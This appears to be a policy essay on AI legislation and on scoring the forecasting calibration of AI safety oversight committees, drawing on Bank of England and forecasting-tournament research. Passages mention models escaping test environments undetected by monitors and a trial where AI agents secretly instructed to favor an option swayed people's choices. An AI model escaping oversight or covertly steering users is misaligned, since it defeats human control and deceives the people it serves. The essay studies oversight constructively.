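Schiff, the sponsor of the MONITOR Act, is unusually frank about the limits of his knowledge. In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he had spent four years learning about AI but was still no expert, yet he was sure that "unenforceable voluntary commitments and self-regulation will not cut it". These positions are consistent because his main evidence was political: he thinks Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and that this failed. His claim that AI was advancing much faster than people had assumed also agrees with the forecasting record.

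Participants in this debate cited China as a reason to act or to be careful, but did not estimate the size of the US lead. Obernolte wanted the United States to remain "the global leader in AI", Schiff did not want to "cede ground to China", and Amodei wanted to "win safely". The size of the lead matters a great deal in assessing a licensing law. A two-month wait for approval would equal a third of a six-month lead but only a sixth of a 12-month one, and it would reduce the lead by less than that if research continued during the wait. A legislator who says that regulation would let China catch up should be able to say roughly how far behind China is.

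Beliefs about how soon harm might come also rested partly on events and partly on advice from the industry. According to LawAI, a research institute, Trahan wrote that the announcement of the Mythos model's hacking abilities had led her to support a federal bill. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Rep. Whitesides's office says the proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act responds to their statement by directing CAISI to track how well AI can develop its own successors. The employees know the technology well, but those who signed were probably more worried than their colleagues.

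### A year of SB 53

Under California's SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies have powers to check their claims. The law does not ask officials to decide whether a model is safe. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Ziosi et al., 2026), says the law is meant to help with an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may be stuck with bad rules, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Governments should be able to learn from the disclosures which rules they need.

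The law has influenced other states. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, compares the law with newer ones in New York and Illinois that also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

It is too early to say whether disclosure has made AI safer. SB 53 did not prevent the incidents of 2026, but it was mainly designed to produce information. Ziosi and her co-authors want California to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. A year after the law passed, they were still writing about the choices California faces "at the beginning of implementation". One of them has since joined Anthropic and one of their advisers has joined OpenAI, so readers have some reason for caution. But their main conclusion, that SB 53 should not be the last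 law on the subject, does not favor the companies.

### Haste, delay or reasonable small steps?

Events in September could support the view that Washington was acting too hastily. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill to let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A day later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill.

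Legislators also changed their minds quickly about state laws. In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed overriding them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The September Senate draft would also have overridden them, but the three December bills would not.

This is weak evidence of haste, because no federal bill became law. The June proposal was a draft for discussion, and a safety group had complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Changing a bill after criticism is what a careful legislature should do. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse, so the sponsors of December's proposals were probably preparing for the next Congress.

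Congress's record shows more delay than urgency. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) found little consensus and a president who still opposed regulation.

At the end of September, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in technology and "elusive" consensus had "rendered obsolete" the principles and proposed laws in a report the House's AI task force had published less than two years earlier. He may well have been right about parts of it, since most forecasters had also expected AI to improve more slowly. But if AI keeps improving this quickly, a later plan would become obsolete too, so fast progress is a better argument for laws that officials can update easily than for having no law.

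Delay doesn't prove that legislators were overconfident, and the public record contains far more evidence of deadlock than of complacency. Johnson evidently knew that AI was changing quickly, and he blamed the delay on disagreement as well as technology. A legislator who thought a disaster was likely could still fail to win a majority, or could prefer no law to one that might help China.

Read generously, the accord and SB 53 are sensible small steps under uncertainty. A small step is reasonable if it produces useful information in time for someone to act on it. SB 53 is a fair attempt at this, because it requires companies to disclose evidence that California can use to improve the law. The accord's signatories accept that turning their promises into law may eventually make sense, but none of the December deadlines requires them to show Congress or the public what the auditors find. If the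 findings stay inside the companies, legislators will have little more evidence for the next law than they had before the accord.

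## How to measure an oversight body's calibration

No overseer at OpenAI, at Anthropic or in Washington has published enough probabilities to score. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has published them for decades, and thousands of volunteers gave them in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence agency. Their experience suggests that an AI safety committee could find out within a year or two whether its members are badly overconfident about test results, safeguards and competitors. It could not use the same method to check their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe.

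### Scoring the Bank of England

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee used fan charts to publish its forecasts of inflation and economic growth. A fan chart shows a range of possible outcomes, which widens with time, and the probability the committee gives to each part of the range. The committee's members are mostly economists, so they know their subject better than most overseers of AI know theirs. But like those overseers, they decide as a group on uncertain evidence, much of it supplied by staff.

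In *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties*, Wallis (2004) compared the inflation forecasts of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee with what had happened by the end of 2003. The central forecasts were unbiased, but the ranges around them were much too wide. Then, in early 2008, the committee gave very little probability to the inflation and growth that followed over the next year, during the financial crisis. It had been too cautious for years about ordinary changes in inflation, but it was still too sure that there would be no crisis.

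*Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts* (Galbraith and van Norden, 2009) scored the calibration and resolution of the Bank committee's forecasts separately. It converted each forecast chart into the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as inflation not exceeding the Bank's target. The inflation forecasts had a small calibration error at very short range, and they had resolution, meaning they distinguished periods of high and low inflation, up to about a year ahead. The growth forecasts had larger errors and almost no resolution beyond a single quarter. A safety committee might similarly predict next month's test results well, while its forecasts for next year contain almost no information.

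In 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, reports that the committee based the ranges in its forecast charts on the size of its past errors, then adjusted their width and tilt by judgment. The adjustments seemed to have little or no basis in data, so they gave "a false sense of precision". He advised the Bank to drop the charts and consider publishing a record of its past errors.

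The Bank's ranges may have been better than the method used to produce them. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found that the ranges for inflation were well calibrated, but those for growth were so only in the near term. Three of the seven researchers worked at the Bank, though they reported faults as well as successes. Informal judgments can be accurate, but the Bank could only learn this by scoring them.

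The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) compares the Bank's central forecasts with several economic models and a survey of outside forecasters. None of these alternatives would have been more accurate than the Bank over the past decade, although the Bank had predicted too much unemployment since 2015. The Bank's worst errors included its mid-2021 inflation forecasts, which were more than 8 percentage points below the 11.1% that inflation reached in late 2022. The Bank's forecasts had become less accurate since 2020, but so had all the alternatives, which suggests that the economy had become harder to predict.

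A committee can also make its views impossible to score. Reuters (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Bank replaced its single forecast with three scenarios because of uncertainty caused by the Iran war. In the mildest, inflation peaks at a little over 3.5% at the end of the year. Taylor, a member of the committee, called this decision unusual in the speech *Central reservations* and said the Bank had made it only once before in recent memory, at the start of the pandemic. Scenarios are a sensible way to prepare for several futures, but nobody can score them unless the committee says how likely each one is. Nor can anyone score the views of a safety committee that discusses a good outcome and a bad one without giving either a probability.

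### What the Good Judgment Project achieved

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, studied 2,860 volunteers who made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions about world affairs. Over three years, the volunteers' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by only 3 percentage points. Training and teamwork together reduced the gap to 1 point.

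The training took about an hour and halved overconfidence over the following year. No one has shown that the effect of Friedman's two-minute warning lasts nearly as long. The training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several opinions and to use statistical models where they could. It warned them about both overconfidence and excessive caution, which may make it less likely to overcorrect.

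Directors shouldn't expect the same result from an hour's training alone. The volunteers had chosen to forecast and practiced for months. The teams also shared forecasts and comments only through a website, so nobody had to disagree with a confident chair in person. Moore and his co-authors cite earlier research in which discussion made groups more overconfident, especially when the most confident members had the most influence.

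Moore and colleagues also mention a 1965 experiment in which psychologists read more and more about a patient's life. Their confidence in their diagnoses grew more than their accuracy did. A long briefing could have the same effect on a safety committee, so it would help to know what members believed before management and their colleagues influenced them.

### A protocol for a safety committee

The following protocol is an original proposal that draws on both precedents. No oversight body appears to have tried it.

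1. A secretary who does not report to management writes about ten questions each quarter. Every question has a deadline within a few months and a clear rule for deciding the answer, which someone outside the company applies.
2. Members read the evidence and privately write down a probability for each question. They do this before they talk to one another or see management's probabilities.
3. Management reveals its probabilities, and the committee discusses the decision. Members then privately write down their probabilities again, just before they vote.
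4. When the answers are known, the secretary calculates separate Brier scores for each member, for the group's median before and after the discussion, and for management.
5. The secretary compares these scores with two simple baselines. One gives every question a 50% chance, and the other repeats last year's frequency for each kind of question.

The questions would be of four kinds.

| Kind of question | Example |
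|---|---|
| Test results | Will the new model solve at least 60% of the problems in a named hacking test? |
| Incidents after release | Will the company confirm a serious incident within 90 days of the release? |
| Safeguard failures | Will outside testers get past the model's biology filter within a month? |
| Rival releases | Will a named rival release a model that beats ours on a named index within three months? |

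The questions about rivals test claims of competitive urgency. When executives argue that the company can't wait, they usually imply that a competitor is about to catch up. The secretary can turn that claim into a question about whether a named competitor will catch up by a specific date. If the committee repeatedly expects rivals to arrive sooner than they do, its members will know to be more skeptical of the argument next time.

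The secretary would not score the votes, since they also depend on how much risk each member will accept.

### Seven members and forty questions

Imagine a committee of seven that answers ten questions of each kind in a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each member gives the same probability to all ten questions of a kind. If p is that probability and f is the share of the ten that come true, the average score for that kind is

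(p − f)² + f × (1 − f)

The former chief executive gives each of ten rival releases a 90% chance, but only two happen. His average score on them is therefore 0.7² + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.65, whereas he would have scored 0.25 by always saying 50%. The table shows every member's first estimates and the other forecasts that the secretary would score.

| Forecaster | Test results (8 of 10 came true) | Incidents (1 of 10) | Safeguard failures (5 of 10) | Rival releases (2 of 10) | Brier score |
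|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning professor | 80% | 10% | 60% | 50% | 0.190 |
| Physician | 70% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 0.210 |
| Economist | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.240 |
| Retired judge | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.240 |
| Retired general | 70% | 30% | 30% | 70% | 0.250 |
| Former regulator | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 0.250 |
| Former chief executive | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 0.330 |
| Group median before discussion | 70% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 0.213 |
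| Group median before the vote | 80% | 10% | 30% | 70% | 0.238 |
| Management | 80% | 10% | 20% | 80% | 0.278 |
| Last year's frequencies | 70% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 0.175 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |

Management's overall score is worse than always saying 50%, but its forecasts of test results and incidents are exactly right. It errs by trusting the safeguards too much and expecting competitors too soon. The committee should therefore keep listening to management about tests but get independent advice about safeguards and competitors.

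The median of the group's first estimates is more accurate than five of the seven members. The discussion then moves the group toward management's views, which slightly improves its forecasts of test results and incidents but worsens its forecasts about safeguards and rivals by more. If the secretary had recorded only the final estimates, nobody would know that the members had been more accurate before they talked.

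Just before voting, the median member thinks there is a 70% chance that a rival will overtake the company within three months, but this happens only 20% of the time. If the committee cut short its safety checks because it expected to be overtaken, it usually did so unnecessarily.

Forecasts based on last year's frequencies scored better than any member's. Next year, the members could start from those frequencies and depart from them only for a specific reason.

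### Splitting the score into three parts

A Brier score alone doesn't show why someone did badly. The secretary can find out by grouping a member's forecasts according to the probability stated, then splitting the score:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability = (1/N) × Σ nₖ × (pₖ − oₖ)²
Resolution = (1/N) × Σ nₖ × (oₖ − o)²
Uncertainty = o × (1 − o)

Here N is the total number of forecasts, nₖ is the number to which the member gave the probability pₖ, oₖ is the share of those that came true, and o is the share of all forecasts that came true. Reliability is the calibration error used in Mandel and Barnes's study of Canadian analysts, so a lower figure is better, despite the name.

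In the example, 16 of the 40 events happened, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for everybody. The retired judge said 60% for 20 questions, of which ten came true, and 20% for the other 20, of which six came true. His results are

Reliability = [20 × (0.6 − 0.5)² + 20 × (0.2 − 0.3)²] ÷ 40 = 0.01
Resolution = [20 × (0.5 − 0.4)² + 20 × (0.3 − 0.4)²] ÷ 40 = 0.01

| Member | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Uncertainty | Brier score |
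|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 |
| Retired judge | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.240 |
| Former chief executive | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.330 |
| Machine learning professor | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.24 | 0.190 |

The economist gave every event a 40% chance, and 40% of the events happened, so her calibration is perfect but her resolution is zero. Anyone who knew the overall frequency could have made the same forecasts without reading any evidence.

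The judge and the former chief executive sorted the questions exactly the same way, so they have the same resolution. The former chief executive scored far worse only because he was too sure. He needs to be less certain, while the economist needs to learn more about AI or rely on someone who has.

The Behavioural Insights Team considers calibration a more realistic goal than resolution, because it thinks everyone can learn to be well calibrated but most people will never achieve high resolution as well. That is good advice for an individual director, but a committee needs some resolution to do its job, so at least one member or adviser must be able to tell a weak safeguard from a strong one.

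The same approach could work for other kinds of forecast, such as a range of dates for a rival's release. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) shows that accurate forecasts of all types, from single numbers to full sets of probabilities, have good calibration and high resolution.

Small differences in these figures mean little. With only ten questions at each probability, the professor's reliability would average nearly 0.02 by chance even if all her probabilities were exactly right. Her actual 0.025 is therefore no evidence of poor calibration. The former chief executive's 0.10 is much too high to be due to chance.

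### How many forecasts are enough?

Suppose a member says she is 90% sure of each of her judgments but is right only 80% of the time. The secretary wants a test that wrongly accuses a well-calibrated member no more than 5% of the time and catches this member 80% of the time. The number of independent judgments it needs is about

[(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

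The number depends heavily on how overconfident the member is.

| How often she is right when 90% sure | Independent judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 85% | about 253 |
| 80% | about 69 |
| 70% | about 20 |
| 57%, like Friedman's officials | about 8 |

A member who makes 40 judgments a year, all with 90% confidence, would reach 69 in less than two years. A 10% forecast counts as 90% confidence that something won't happen. If only a quarter of her judgments were that confident, she would need almost seven years to make 69 of them. A committee can therefore detect gross overconfidence fairly quickly, but it should not rank members whose scores are close.

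The judgments also have to be independent, but many won't be, because one faulty monitor could cause several of the safeguard failures that members are forecasting. If questions come in groups of five about the same model and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the secretary needs 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many judgments, or about 125.

Seven members of an oversight body who answer the same ten questions don't provide 70 independent judgments. If all of them are sure that a filter will hold and it fails, a single event makes all seven wrong. The Bank of England's forecasts have a similar problem. Two-year forecasts made one quarter apart have seven of their eight quarters in common, so a single shock can make both wrong.

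Some results are still clear. The former chief executive was 90% sure of each of his 40 judgments but right about only 24. Even if those 40 provided no more information than ten independent judgments, a well-calibrated person would have only about a 1% chance of getting 60% or fewer right. The secretary could collect more evidence about the other members by asking about several models and about incidents at other companies.

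### Catastrophes and distant questions

No practical number of years would be enough to score forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose one member agrees with Christiano's estimate of a 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control over the next year, while another puts it at 1%. The first expects a year without a catastrophe with 96% probability and the second with 99%. An observer who began by thinking that either member was equally likely to be right would, after a quiet year, give the second a probability of

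0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.96) ≈ 50.8%

If the risk stayed the same each year, the odds would reach 20 to 1 in the second member's favor after about 97 quiet years.

The committee could learn more by breaking a catastrophe into steps. For example, a model might escape from its test environment, the monitors might miss it, and staff might fail to stop it in time. Several companies' models escaped from tests in 2026, so members could forecast the early steps and score those forecasts. They would still be guessing at the chance that an escaped model could do irreversible damage, which may be what they disagree about most.

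Skill at short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. The Bank's growth forecasts lost almost all their resolution after one quarter, and in the 2022 forecasting tournament, people's short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. The secretary should therefore report scores separately for each time horizon.

A bad short-term score is more informative than a good one. Someone who predicts test results well might know nothing about the world in 2035. But if she is usually wrong when she is sure about the next three months, her colleagues have little reason to trust her confident predictions about the next decade.

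### When a decision changes the outcome

The Bank of England often influences the events it forecasts. When inflation rose after 2021, the Bank raised interest rates further than its forecasts had assumed, which partly offset its underestimate of inflation. A safety committee will also influence the events it forecasts, which makes its calibration harder to measure. If members say that a safeguard will probably fail, engineers may repair it, and the forecast will then look wrong because it prompted the repair.

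A partial solution is to ask a conditional question, such as "If the company releases the model by March 1 with its current filter, will testers get past the filter by April 1?" The secretary cancels the question if the company delays the release or changes the filter. Members can also answer a version that assumes a delay, so that they consider both choices before they vote.

The conditions have to be realistic. In February 2021, the Bank projected high unemployment partly because its rules required it to assume that a government program supporting wages during the pandemic would end. Bernanke notes that people widely expected the program to continue. If a committee's question assumed that no rival would respond to a release, members could answer it sensibly and learn almost nothing about their real situation.

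Even with conditional questions, the committee gets more feedback about the models it approves than about those it blocks. Testing blocked models in secure conditions would help, and so would checking what happens when a competitor releases a similar model. The problem affects questions about rivals' release dates less, because the committee has little influence over those dates.

### Gaming and lawsuits

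The Brier score has a useful protection against dishonest answers. Suppose a member believes that an event has probability q but writes down p. The score she should expect is

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

This is lowest when p equals q, so she does best by writing what she believes.

The protection fails if members compete for the top score, because a few lucky extreme forecasts can beat a careful record, and members may exaggerate to win. The committee should therefore avoid prizes and league tables, and show members their individual scores in private. The first estimates would be more trustworthy than the second, which a member might exaggerate to match an argument she has just made.

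Management could improve its score by suggesting only easy questions. Comparing everyone with the baselines reduces this problem, since last year's frequencies would score well on easy questions too. But the secretary should still choose the questions. A committee could also avoid bad scores by approving only the simplest, safest models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares this sort of behavior to that of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients.

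Lawsuits may be a harder problem. If a director wrote down a 15% chance of a serious incident, voted for the release anyway, and the incident happened, the victims' lawyers would want to show her estimate to a court. Directors who worry about this may write 1% regardless of what they believe, or refuse to take part.

Rosenbacke and his co-authors argue that a record defends a reasonable decision that turned out badly. This would apply to a director who explained why the benefits justified a 15% risk and what she did to reduce it, but a court might disagree. Keeping no formal record would not necessarily protect her either. OpenAI has no known register of its directors' estimates, yet reporters obtained emails about security warnings that its executives had received.

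An outside secretary could hold the individual estimates and publish only the group's yearly scores, though a court might still demand the estimates themselves. Legislators could protect these records from use in lawsuits, but this would make it harder for people harmed by a release to prove that directors knew about the danger. The protection should therefore probably cover only the estimates, not the evidence behind them.

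### Decision registers and planted flaws

Some proposals from late 2026 would make calibration easier to measure. Rosenbacke and his colleagues want AI developers to keep a register of important decisions. Before acting, a company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who made the decision and whether anyone could still reverse it. It would add the outcome later. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary.

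Reviewers would judge how the company made the decision, including whether it disclosed its evidence and answered warnings in writing. This is fairer than judging by results, because a careful committee can be unlucky. But a committee could follow every step and still be far too confident each time. Adding probabilities to the register would let the supervisor check for overconfidence across many decisions.

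The register would also count how many decisions changed after a challenge. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this number is more informative than how often a company stopped something. If the members' second set of private probability estimates rarely differed from the first after a specialist objected, the objections would probably have little influence on the votes either.

Developers would also publish how long they took to build each model and how long an independent team took to check it. A supervisor could compare these figures with the forecasts about rivals to see how urgency affects checking. It might find that checks became shorter whenever the committee expected a rival's release, and that most of those releases came later than expected. The authors don't claim to have shown that their measures would work. They want the supervisor to keep the raw records because companies could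 manipulate the figures.

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, are more concerned that people will approve whatever AI agents recommend. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) want developers to disclose which major decisions they reserve for humans, such as starting a large training run or shutting down a group of agents. They cite a trial in which people's AI agents had secret instructions to favor one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time.

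One suggestion is to test an oversight body's members by giving them some deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many they reject. US airport security already does something similar by inserting fake images of weapons into screeners' X-ray displays.

A safety committee could use planted flaws to measure calibration as well. Before each vote, members would state the probability that the proposal contained a serious planted flaw. The secretary would know the answer immediately, so the committee could collect dozens of judgments without waiting for real incidents. The secretary would have to reveal each flaw before anyone acted on the vote, and include enough sound proposals that members couldn't score well by rejecting everything. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results would probably overstate members' usual vigilance.
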